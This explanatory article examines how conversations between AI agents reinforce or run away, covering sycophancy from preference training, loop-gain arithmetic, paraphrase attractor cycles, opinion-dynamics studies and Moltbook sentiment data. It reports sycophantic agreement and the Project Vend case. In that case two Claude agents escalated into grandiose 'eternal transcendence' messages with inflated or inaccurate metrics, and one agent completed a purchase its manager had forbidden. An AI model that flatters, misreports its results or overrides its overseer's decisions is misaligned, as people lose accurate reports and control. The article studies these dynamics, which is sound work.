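# Mutual reinforcement and runaway dynamics in long conversations between AI agents

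## What happens, technically, when AI agents talk to each other?

A large language model is a program that continues a text. Most people use one as a chatbot, but developers also connect models to each other. One model might negotiate the price of a hotel room with another, or write code that another reviews, and they may exchange dozens of messages before a person looks at the result. A model that acts over several steps like this, with instructions and often with tools and memory, is called an agent.

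When two agents converse, each one's output becomes the other's input. This allows mutual reinforcement, in which a mistake in one message makes another likelier in the reply, or a compliment draws a warmer one. The effect often doesn't escalate, because the partner objects or both agents settle on a position. But sometimes it becomes a runaway, where a claim, an emotion or a style of writing keeps growing from turn to turn. Mutual reinforcement and runaways both depend on how chat models work and how programmers connect them.

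### How a chat model writes a message

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, usually a word or part of a word. The program running the model picks a fragment according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the message is complete. The text the model takes in is called its context. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change during the conversation, so the fifth message can influence the sixth only through the context.

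In a chat, the context is a list of messages, each with a role. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), a study of pairs of models that solve mazes together, describes three roles that most current models recognise. The system message, or system prompt, contains standing instructions about who the assistant is and what it should and must not do. User messages contain what a person has submitted, and assistant messages contain what the model wrote earlier. Some formats add a role for the results of tools such as a database query. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists observations and other external input under "user" as well, so the label can cover nearly anything that came from outside the model.

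### Connecting two models

The chat format has no label for a second model, so the simplest solution is to label the other agent's messages "user", as if a person had written them. A small relay program gets a message from agent A, pastes it into agent B's context as "user", gets B's reply, and pastes that into A's context, also as "user". Both contexts then contain the same conversation with the labels swapped, so A's messages are labeled "assistant" in A's context and "user" in B's.

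Davidson and colleagues point out two problems. First, training can make models sycophantic toward users, with a tendency to agree with or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or the task. An agent may therefore defer to another program as it would to a user. Second, some providers reject a message history that begins with an assistant message, so the experimenter has to invent a first "user" message, and nobody knows exactly how much that message influences the rest of the conversation.

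The relay program can instead give each agent the conversation so far as one long transcript, like the script of a play. Davidson and colleagues think this weakens the pull towards deference, but it also abandons the back-and-forth format that the model was trained to use. Their own solution keeps the alternating messages and adds a system prompt explaining that the "user" merely forwards messages from another agent, each with a prefix marking its source. This tells the model that its partner is a machine, although the partner's words still arrive in the user's slot.

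An experiment on agents that bargain shows how the rest of the machinery fits together. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, set a customer's agent against a seller's agent in hotel booking, car sales and supply-chain purchasing. The customer's system prompt in the hotel case names its identity, tells it to book a room for a human, and lists private requirements: one night, a king bed, Wi-Fi, at most $150. It also contains a scoring rule, under which every dollar saved below the budget earns a point. The hotel's agent has a different prompt and a different rule, which rewards profit. Neither agent has access to the other's instructions, tools or reasoning; only the messages cross. (In a good share of these conversations one agent, usually the customer's, began to talk as its partner's role would, a failure that the researchers call echoing.)

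A turn is one message by one participant, but an agent can take several steps to produce it. In this experiment, an agent could call its model up to ten times within a turn and consult an inventory or a price list before replying. Those lookups matter because they bring in facts from outside the conversation. Any such fact is an outside check, whether it comes from a test result, a database record or a person's correction. Two agents without tools or a human reader have only their training and each other's messages to go on.

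An agent's memory is text that the surrounding program saves and puts back into the context later. In *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark in which agents play human participants in a discussion, each agent's context begins with a system prompt that sets its persona. User messages then give its demographic profile, its initial opinion, and the posts and conversations from earlier rounds. An assertion from one conversation can therefore become input to a later one, and the context may not show whether anyone verified it.

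Agents now converse in several settings besides negotiation. In a debate, the experimenter gives two or more agents a question or opposing positions, and they argue for several rounds. In a manager-and-worker arrangement, one agent divides up a job and another carries it out. In an author-and-reviewer arrangement, one writes and the other criticises. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the CAMEL framework of 2023 as an early example of such pairs, in which two models with complementary roles work through a coding task by talking. Larger groups may share a message board, where each post can enter the context of many agents at once and any of them might accept a mistaken one.

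### Copies, strangers and judges

Two agents in a conversation may run on the same model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) calls this self-play, and a conversation between different models mixed-play. In its experiments, agents discussed twenty controversial topics for twenty turns each, usually with one agent in favour and one against. In self-play, the two agents have identical weights but separate contexts and usually different system prompts. Both agents share the model's leanings, so self-play shows where those leanings take a conversation without the influence of a different model, while mixed-play shows which model influences the other.

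Self-play differs from one model thinking for longer. Davidson and colleagues hid about half the cells of a maze from each of two copies of a model, so the copies had to pool what they knew. They compared each pair with a single model that received both partial maps. Nearly all of the 32 models they tested did worse as a pair. Some of the problems were basic, such as one copy of Grok 3 giving coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row.

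Experiments like these produce more text than people can read, so researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or classifies the output of other models. Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to check more than 2,500 conversations for cases where an agent had abandoned its role. Human reviewers read 150 of the conversations without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with it on 91.1% of them. But when the same team ran four different judges on one sample, the share of conversations classified as failures ranged from 28.0% to 46.2%. A difference between two models scored by the same judge is therefore more reliable than the absolute failure rate for either.

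### Why a chat model tends to agree

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a vast body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from prompts paired with good responses. Then, in preference training, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the chat model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. This last procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

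People like to hear that they are right, and the data reflect it. As *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts, an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater would prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what follows from such a bias. In the idealised version of preference training, the new probability of a reply is

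new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z,

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Now take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let p be the probability that the untrained model goes along with it. The probability of going along then changes by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the replies that agree and m₀ the same average over the replies that correct the user. Everything except the bracket (m₁ − m₀) is positive, so that bracket decides the direction. If agreeing replies earn more on this measure, sycophancy rises.

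Suppose, as an invented example, that the model agrees with the false statement 30% of the time, every agreeing reply earns one unit more reward than every correction, and β is 1. After training, the model agrees about 54% of the time. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would agree about 2.7% of the time afterwards. The second increase is smaller because p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user, so there is little agreement for training to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards tilted towards agreement were common, and that the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

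*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection to this usual account of where sycophancy comes from. It measured sycophancy in three small open models (of 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters) after each stage of training, on three benchmarks. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. By the end of instruction tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. On the benchmark for flattering a user's self-image, the big increase came with instruction tuning, from roughly 41–53% to 75–84%.

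The two findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the reward favours agreement, training on it increases agreement. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred replies in their preference data leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, in all three model families. But most of the models' shift towards sycophancy had happened before preference training, and instruction tuning had exposed them to between 7 and 43 times as many examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the instruction data came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced instruction tuning indirectly. It is unknown whether the result holds for the largest models, because their developers do not publish versions from the intermediate stages of training.

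For conversations between agents, where this tendency comes from matters less than the result, which is a model somewhat inclined to agree with whatever appears in the "user" role. Benchmarks for this tendency present the model with what looks like a person, so they don't show how far it carries over when the "user" is another program.

### Three courses a conversation can take

Suppose two agents exchange six messages while preparing a note on a web shop. In the first message, one agent, an analyst, reports that a new checkout page has raised weekly orders by 12%, from 1,000 to 1,120. The figure is misleading because the earlier week contained a public holiday, and an ordinary week brings 1,100 orders.

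In one version, the second agent, an editor, asks which weeks the analyst compared. The analyst gives the dates, and the editor looks them up in the order database and reports the holiday. The analyst recalculates and gets a rise of just under 2%, and the editor ends the exchange by writing that the page made little difference. The correction depended on the editor checking data outside the conversation.

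In another version, the editor calls the result clear and asks for a sentence to print. The analyst writes one that includes the 12% figure, the editor shortens it, the analyst accepts the shorter wording, and the editor confirms. The two have converged, meaning that they agree and their positions have stopped changing. The claim has not grown between the first message and the sixth, but it is still wrong. The conversation could have gone the same way, word for word, if the analyst's figure had been right, so the agreement is not evidence that the figure is right or wrong.

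The third version begins a little more warmly. The editor calls the result remarkable and adds that the page must have removed customers' fear of paying online. The analyst treats this guess as a finding and concludes that the design would lift sales in any shop. The editor describes it as a discovery about human trust. The analyst replies that it overturns the accepted theory of consumer behaviour, and in the sixth message the editor urges the company to commit its whole budget to the design. Neither agent has opened the database, and each has treated the other's last claim as established and gone a step further. "Runaway" refers only to this third version, and six messages can only suggest it, because the growth might stop at the eighth.

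Correction and convergence are both common. Correction can be useful: Ko and Geiping cite work by Du and colleagues (2024) in which debate between models gave more factual answers than a single model did. Convergence can go so far that the agents stop making progress. Davidson and colleagues watched copies of Claude Sonnet 4 get stuck in a loop, seeking agreement about the last move through a maze instead of proposing the next one. In discussions that Ko and Geiping ran without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support for the propositions and did not simply drift towards the extreme. Grok 4.1 was fairly favourable, while Claude Haiku was somewhat below neutral.

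## Why would two models amplify a claim instead of correcting it?

In the web-shop example, one editor opened the order database and removed the error, but the other admired the result and made the error grow. Two language models might both act like the second editor because they share the same leanings, continue whatever text is in front of them, or stand by what they have already written. Training may also have rewarded agreement, or no outside fact may enter the conversation. Some of these mechanisms can make a claim grow, while others can only preserve it, and simple arithmetic shows the difference.

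### Loop gain

Let x be the size of a deviation, for instance how far the agents overstate the effect of the checkout page. Suppose that agent A's reply multiplies the deviation it reads by g_A, and agent B's reply multiplies it by g_B. One full exchange, with a message from each, then turns x into

g × x, where g = g_A × g_B.

The factor g is the loop gain. The values below are invented for illustration, not fitted to real conversations.

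Twenty exchanges multiply x by 6.7 if g = 1.1 and shrink it to 0.12 of its original size if g = 0.9, but a reader would not notice the difference between those gains in a single reply. Whether the deviation grows depends only on the product of the two agents' gains, so a damping partner can stop an amplifying one. If one agent exaggerates by 30% (a gain of 1.3) and the other tones things down by 30% (0.7), the loop gain is 0.91 and the deviation fades. If both agents had a gain of 1.3, twenty exchanges would multiply x by more than 36,000. That is unrealistic because there is a limit to how extreme the models' text can get, and a real runaway must slow down near that limit.

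A model may also lean in some direction whatever its partner wrote. Call the amount that this adds in each exchange b, so that x becomes g × x + b. If g is below 1, the conversation settles at the level where another exchange changes nothing:

x = g × x + b, which gives x = b/(1 − g).

With b = 1, x settles at 2 if g is 0.5 and at 10 if g is 0.9, regardless of where it starts. It can approach that level slowly. Starting from zero with g = 0.9, x reaches 4.1 after five exchanges and 8.8 after twenty, so someone who read only the beginning could easily mistake this for a runaway. If g is exactly 1, x grows by b with every exchange and never settles.

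### Small biases and shared leanings

In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, the blogger Scott Alexander offers a well-known explanation of this kind for why two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, left to talk to each other, drift into rapturous talk of spiritual bliss. He compares this to asking an image generator to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce the result, and so on. After many rounds, the people in the picture had turned into grotesque caricatures of Black people. Alexander suspects that the generator has a slight bias towards adding ethnic diversity, which is hardly visible in one image but builds up with each copy. He suggests that Claude has a similar bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss, which doesn't show in an answer about flatworm genetics but accumulates over hundreds of exchanges "absent any grounding".

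Ko and Geiping summarise this proposal as each model returning a slightly intensified version of its partner's positive tendencies. That is a somewhat different mechanism, because intensifying what the partner wrote means a gain above 1, whereas Alexander's account needs only the same small push b, repeated. But a small push leads to an extreme only if the gain g is close to 1. With b = 0.1, the conversation settles at 0.2 if g is 0.5 and at 10 if g is 0.99. Alexander's proposal therefore also needs something that makes each agent carry forward nearly everything its partner wrote. He offers no measurements and calls it "just a theory".

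There is better evidence that built-in leanings exist and determine the opinions a conversation ends with. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) gave two agents starting opinions on statements about subjects such as climate change, free will, and pizza versus sushi, and let them argue for five rounds. After each round, the researchers asked both agents to rate their opinion from −2 to 2, then deleted the question and answer from the context so they would not affect the discussion. They modelled every change of opinion as the sum of four pulls: towards the partner's opinion, the language model's own default on the topic, agreement with whatever the statement was, and the first speaker's opening opinion.

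In most of the six models tested, the pull towards the default was strongest, followed by the partner's influence. Opinions moved mainly in the first round or two and then hardly at all. This fits the formula above quite closely. If both agents hold opinion x and a pull of strength β draws them towards a default a, then x becomes (1 − β) × x + β × a. The gain g is 1 − β and the push b is β × a, so the level b/(1 − g) equals the default a. Brockers and colleagues also trained copies of one model, Mixtral, on opinionated Telegram messages about climate change, and the point where its discussions settled moved accordingly. This is causal evidence that a model's leaning sets the endpoint, and it is consistent with the model-specific endpoints that Ko and Geiping observed in self-play. It is weaker evidence about runaways because the opinion scale stops at 2, which leaves little room for one.

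Two copies of one model reinforce each other because they lean the same way. If A adds b_A and B adds b_B, a full exchange adds g_B × b_A + b_B, so the contributions of models with opposite leanings partly cancel out.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to separate the built-in leaning from the influence of others by placing identical agents on a square grid. Each agent learned whether its four neighbours were in the state "yes" or "no" and then had to choose a state for itself. De Nobili fitted the replies to

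ln(P/(1 − P)) = 2 × (h + J × k),

where P is the probability of one of the two answers, h measures the built-in preference for it, J the influence of the neighbours, and k the number of neighbours with that answer minus the number with the other. For Llama 3.1 8B at the least random setting, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. Putting those values into the formula with all four neighbours opposed (k = −4) still gives the preferred answer a probability of 94%.

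The built-in preference outweighed the neighbours' influence in all three small models De Nobili tested. He argues that in that situation, a hundred agreeing copies are no stronger evidence than one agent asked a hundred times. However, his agents had nothing to argue about, and the preference may have been partly for the word "yes". To check, he repeated the runs with the two labels swapped. Two of the models gave roughly mirror-image results, but Mistral 7B did not.

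Identical agents share a personality as well as weights. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used prompts to assign personalities to agents in simulated social networks. Networks of similar personalities became echo chambers with broad consensus, while more varied networks kept a wider spread of opinion.

### Continuing the text

A context full of superlatives makes another superlative more likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a simple loop that may show this tendency. They asked a model to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase its own paraphrase, for fifteen rounds. The wording settled into a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one before last. In one example about the United States Senate, the paraphrases called the filibuster a "safeguard to prevent" something, then a "protection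 to stop" it, then a "safeguard to prevent" it again.

Wang and colleagues scored the cycles by comparing each version with the one two steps earlier, where a score of 1 means the two are identical. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on English sentences and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The cycle persisted when they switched at random between four prompts, and when they alternated between four models. They also tried editing 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

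The model saw only the latest version, so it could not have copied the version before that. It had apparently reached two wordings that were each a very likely paraphrase of the other. When Wang and colleagues also supplied the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Part of the effect came from keeping the most probable of ten candidates in each round, and choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the process becomes so predictable.

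Two different models can also get stuck in a loop, even without preference training. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected versions of Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B that had only been pre-trained. Neither model had instructions, and each received only the other's latest output. Of 50 conversations, 35 fell into repetition within 25 turns from each model. In one, a text about train stations at night ended as a list of local places the writer liked to visit, such as the grocery store, the post office and the library.

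But a loop of this sort isn't a runaway, because the wording stops changing and nothing becomes grander or more certain. The models' tendency to continue the text explains why a claim persists once it is in the conversation, which is roughly what Alexander's proposal requires. It could also explain growth if each message has gone further than the last and the models continue that pattern. These experiments can't test that possibility, because the models never read a long enough sequence to pick up such a trend.

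### Standing by earlier messages

An agent that endorses a claim in one message may defend it in the next. Ko and Geiping cite Lehr and colleagues (2025), who found that models' expressed attitudes shifted after their own output, an effect resembling cognitive dissonance. They also cite work by Simhi and colleagues (2026) on models trapped by the history of a conversation. Researchers have also measured how much a chatbot's messages to a person influence the chatbot's later messages.

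Consistency can also help correct a claim, though. An editor who began by questioning the 12% figure would, by the same mechanism, keep questioning it and so help to keep the claim from growing. An agent's own text also has limited influence on it. Brockers and colleagues instilled each starting opinion with a monologue that the same model had generated, and most agents still moved towards the model's default opinion within a round.

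### Rewarded agreement

A model's trained tendency to agree with the "user", and so with another model in that role, extends beyond matters of fact. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessively protecting the image users want to have of themselves, which would include praising an idea because its author seems proud of it. Sycophancy may also get worse as a conversation gets longer. Ko and Geiping cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that the loss of accuracy from sycophancy compounds over a dialogue. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) describes how the context of long conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views.

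Agreement alone doesn't amplify a claim, because an agent that repeats its partner's claim unchanged has a gain of exactly 1. For the claim to grow, the agreeing agent has to add something to it, as it often does when it flatters.

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025) challenges the idea that sycophancy explains convergence at all. The researchers simulated populations of 140 agents, all running on either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. The agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement about the ship. In each encounter, one agent argued its view, and the other could accept it and move one step towards it, reject it, or ignore it. Most populations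 converged on agreement, whether the statement was that the ship was the same or that it was different.

In that first version, Cau and colleagues described the agents as agreeable and sycophantic. The journal article, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), instead attributes convergence to a directional bias in what agents accept. In a revised manuscript of the earlier paper, Cau and colleagues report that Mistral agents accepted the partner's view more than 60% of the time when it was more favourable to the statement than their own, but as little as 20% of the time when it was less favourable. An agent that gave in to its partner would have accepted both equally often. Llama agents showed a weaker bias in the same direction, but when the statement claimed that the ship was different, they settled on mild disagreement.

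The acceptance rates are good evidence against indiscriminate deference to the partner, at least for Mistral. Cau and colleagues also make a weaker argument. They simulated agents that always accept, found that most ended in strong disagreement, and concluded that the real agents must have been doing something else. But a rule that moves every listener one step towards its partner is symmetric, so from a balanced start there is no reason to expect agents to end up at one end of the scale rather than the other. Some further asymmetry was probably built into the simulation.

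The agents in Cau and colleagues' study may have been deferring to the prompt. They favored the statement it contained whichever way the experimenter phrased it, which looks a lot like the agreement bias that Brockers and colleagues measured separately. Training that rewards agreeable answers could produce this push towards the statement (b in the terms used above), but the results leave its source open. The agents also often failed to reject bad arguments. An automatic classifier marked about a fifth of the arguments as fallacious, and in the balanced populations those arguments still changed the listener's opinion between 54% and 71% of the time.

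### Nothing from outside

The absence of an outside check leaves the other mechanisms undisturbed but does not itself amplify a claim. Maiti and colleagues ran 50 conversations with no outside input, and 15 of them did not fall into repetition. The opinions that Brockers and colleagues tracked also settled down without any fact-checking.

The amount of checking needed depends on the gain, g. If a check removes a share c of the deviation in every exchange, the gain becomes g × (1 − c). With g = 1.1, the deviation shrinks if each check removes more than about 9% of it. A check made only every fifth exchange has to remove more than about 38%, because the deviation grows in between. The check must also bring in information about the claim. The random edits in the paraphrasing experiment came from outside the loop too, but they changed the wording without making any sentence more accurate.

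### An experiment to separate the mechanisms

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) points out that no earlier study had compared rival mathematical accounts of opinion change while also varying the language model under a matched procedure. Such a study could start by measuring gain and push separately. The experimenter would run the same conversation many times with a small exaggeration planted in the first message and many times with a large one, then subtract one set's average from the other's. The push adds the same amount to both sets, so it cancels, and after n exchanges the gap between the averages is g^n times the original gap, where g is the gain. If the gap widens, the gain is above 1. If it closes while both sets drift the same way, a push is causing the drift.

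Some runs should replace one agent with messages recorded from a different conversation. If the remaining agent escalates just as much when nobody is responding to it, the reinforcement isn't mutual. Making further changes one at a time would test each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Change to the conversation | Expected result if the mechanism matters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared leanings | Swap one copy for a model that leans the other way | The conversation settles at a different level |
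| Continuing the text | Rewrite earlier messages in flat language with the same content | Later messages escalate less |
| Standing by earlier messages | Keep every word, but attribute the agent's own messages to someone else | The agent drops a false claim more readily |
| Rewarded agreement | Move the partner's messages out of the "user" role | The agent objects more often |
| No outside check | Let the agent look up a relevant fact, or an irrelevant one | Only the relevant fact shrinks the deviation |

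Relabelling the messages is the most useful of these changes because it helps distinguish an agent that is continuing the text from one that is standing by what it said earlier. Deleting the agent's earlier messages would weaken both tendencies. Changing only the name attached to them keeps the wording the same, so any difference in behaviour must come from who is said to have written them.

The experimenter should also reverse the statement under discussion, as Cau and colleagues did, to tell whether a model is deferring to its partner or to the prompt. To test whether training is responsible, the experimenter would have to run the same conversations on versions of a model saved after pre-training, instruction tuning and preference training. Comparing only the last two could miss most of the effect, because sycophancy appeared early in the models that Yang and colleagues studied.

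## How do emotion and grandiose claims escalate between agents?

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, let an agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius got a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Cash was supposed to make Claudius more disciplined, but the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In terms of loop gain, Cash was meant to damp Claudius's behavior but, at least on those nights, amplified it.

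### A manager that rarely refused

In the first phase, Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because it readily gave out discounts and free goods. For the second phase, Anthropic moved it to newer versions of Claude (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), gave it better tools for tracking stock and prices, and added Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel. In the Latent Space podcast episode *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund recall that they prompted Cash very firmly to put profit first.

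One of Cash's ordinary business messages already has an inflated tone. Cash congratulates Claudius on taking $408.75 in a day, 208% of the target, forbids prices with a margin below 50%, and ends with "Build the empire", although the business was a small fridge in a corner. Cash also reports revenue so far of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but gives the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

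After Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Claudius also asked Cash for permission to treat customers leniently, and Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests while approving about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of Cash.

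According to Backlund, Cash would start out strict, Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation, and Cash would approve an exception. After enough back and forth, the two agents held the same view. Petersson guesses that both were still helpful assistants "deep down", and that hours of conversation brought this out because their own messages filled the context and left little room for anything external. That fits the account of shared leanings in the previous section, but Andon Labs did not test it, for instance by running Cash on a different model.

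### Two messages from one night

Anthropic quotes two messages from the overnight conversations, the second evidently a reply to the first. Cash opens its message with "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and two emojis, and announces an "ultimate final achievement". It then gives a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes and reports a rise from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". In sales, a pipeline is the set of deals a business hopes to close. Anthropic doesn't explain what the $527 counts, but it is a modest sum, and Cash adds a claim of unlimited future deals to it. The four continents are also doubtful, because even after the shop expanded to New York and London, it had machines on only two continents.

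Claudius's reply begins with "PERFECT!" and repeats Cash's opening phrase word for word. Claudius then treats the announcement as an award, calling it the "ultimate final recognition" and the "absolute pinnacle of achievement". Claudius also lists three statements in quotation marks, each with a tick beside it, as if confirming what Cash had said. The first is the opening phrase again. The second, about an eternal and infinite mission, is not in the message from Cash that Anthropic shows, so Claudius either took it from an earlier message or made it up. The third adds "beyond all existence" to Cash's "ultimate final achievement".

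Claudius's reply ends with a set of "metrics". It repeats the duration and the money exactly as Cash gave them, but the four continents become "4 continents transcendent". Claudius also adds a figure of its own, 27 notes that chronicle the "ultimate journey". It therefore kept Cash's numbers the same but made the language around them grander. The metrics make the message look like a business report, although neither message mentions an order, customer or payment.

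Both agents also kept declaring the conversation complete without ending it. Each "ultimate final" message gave the other agent something to answer, and that agent could outdo it only with an even more final message.

The evidence that the tone escalated over a whole night comes from people who saw the logs, since two messages can't show it. Anthropic describes the conversations as "spiralling off", and Petersson recalls more and more capital letters and existential or religious language. Andon Labs grouped the agents' messages by meaning, and a language model labelled one of the clusters religious, existential and transcendent. This suggests that the theme came up repeatedly, but Anthropic gives no count of such nights and no turn-by-turn measurements.

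In daytime business, one outside fact could stop the agents' enthusiasm. An engineer asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Cash called the idea brilliant, drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each, and suggested using the same model for other bulk purchases. Claudius saw no problem either. Then an employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans this kind of contract, and Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for the "overreach".

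Anthropic reports that more aggressive prompting eventually solved some of Cash's problems, including the nightly spiritual talk, but it gives no before-and-after figures. Backlund says that with a later Sonnet model the two agents divided the work quite well, with Cash taking on new projects and Claudius handling the daily requests. Their tone had also changed. When Claudius completed a purchase that Cash had just forbidden, Cash complained that this was the third time and said they would have to discuss Claudius's job. The prompting, the later model and the division of labour could each have helped to end the spiritual talk.

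### When the agents start in opposite moods

Controlled experiments show less escalation. In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model talk to each other while playing fictional people in contrasting moods. The system prompt specified each character's valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). One agent opened with a scripted greeting that matched its mood, the conversation continued for 20 rounds, and a separate model estimated the valence and arousal of every message. The researchers tested four open models, all small by current standards, and averaged the results over ten conversations.

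In one setup, both characters were very excited, but one was happy and the other unhappy. The agents began about two levels apart on a five-level scale of valence (how positive or negative an emotion is). The table gives the average gap in the first and last exchanges.

| Model | Gap in valence at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
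| Mistral | 1.9 | 1.4 |

A calm, neutral partner also made an agitated, unhappy agent more positive with all four models, and slightly less agitated with three of them. When the researchers paired an excited, happy agent with a calm, neutral one, both moved toward a middle level of arousal.

A shrinking gap shows only that the agents became more alike, which can also happen when both get carried away, as in a Llama 3.2 conversation that Fazzi and colleagues reproduce. Alex, the unhappy character, expects another disaster, and Marie laughs and suggests that they both enjoy the ride. Alex objects, but then calls the thrill of not knowing exhilarating. Marie replies that the two of them will innovate and disrupt the status quo, and Alex proposes throwing caution to the wind. By the fifth message, they are celebrating a venture that neither has described.

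The gap might also have closed without either agent influencing the other, if both drifted back to the model's usual tone. The models wrote in a milder tone than their prompts demanded even when their partner was a neutral script. Conversation with another agent moderated them further, which suggests some mutual influence, but Fazzi and colleagues did not run 20 rounds against a fixed partner to measure it. Their scoring model is also imprecise, and its scores correlate with human ratings at between 0.59 and 0.72.

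### Moods on a social network for agents

Moltbook is a social network on which agents post, comment and vote while people can only watch. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from Moltbook's first months. An automatic classifier labelled each text negative, neutral or positive. It agreed with human labels on 84% of the 300 texts checked.

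Negative posts attracted 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but the comments were mostly not negative themselves.

| What the reply answers | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negative text | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| A neutral text | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| A positive text | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

Some of the mood carries over from a text to its replies. When Ben chaabane and colleagues shuffled the replies at random, about 20% of those attached to negative texts were negative, compared with 29.7% in the actual order. The percentages also allow a rough estimate of the gain, which is the fraction of a difference in mood that carries over to the reply. If negative counts as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as +1, the average reply scores −0.13 after a negative text and +0.34 after a positive one. A difference of 2 between the original texts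 becomes a difference of 0.46 between the replies, a gain of about 0.23. Two replies in a row would have a gain of about 0.05, far below the 1 needed for growth.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. A reply may be negative because the topic is unpleasant, regardless of the tone of the text it answers, which would make the true gain even lower. But the classifier has no label above "positive", so it would record no change if a reply turned mild approval into ecstasy, and it would rate the exchange between Claudius and Cash as stable.

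Ben chaabane and colleagues focus mainly on negativity, but the table also shows that positive replies were 18 percentage points more common after positive texts than among comments overall. The corresponding difference for negative replies after negative texts was only 10 points. Positive tone therefore seems to persist better than negative tone on Moltbook. Neither lasts very well, since replies further down a thread were more often neutral than first replies.

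Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied 148,000 agents during Moltbook's first month and used a language model to detect conflict, defined as open antagonism towards another agent. When a post was antagonistic, 13.7% of its comments were too, compared with 3.6% for other posts. When an early comment was antagonistic, the antagonistic share of later replies rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. They call conflict contagious, though here again a divisive topic could produce the same numbers. Most antagonistic comments received no reply, and the replies that did come were mostly neutral.

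Long exchanges were very rare on Moltbook. In Feng and colleagues' data, two thirds of posts had no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations included a reply to a reply. More than half of the posts were machine-formatted messages from a token-trading scheme. If few agents answered these messages and the classifier counted them as neutral, the messages would also exaggerate how much more attention negative posts get. Moltbook provides good evidence about how agents react to a single message, but little about what two agents would write to each other after twelve hours.

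### Consoling a colleague

Distress could escalate in the same way as triumph, with one agent complaining, the other sympathising, and the first complaining more. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured the second step, how an agent responds to distress, in five recent models. In one test, an agent managed a coding subagent while an automated reviewer insulted the subagent's work. The managers consoled their subagents in 33% of 500 runs, with rates ranging from 1% for Grok 4.3 to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. In 91% of the runs with consolation, the manager also told the subagent to ignore the insults, perhaps to get it back to work.

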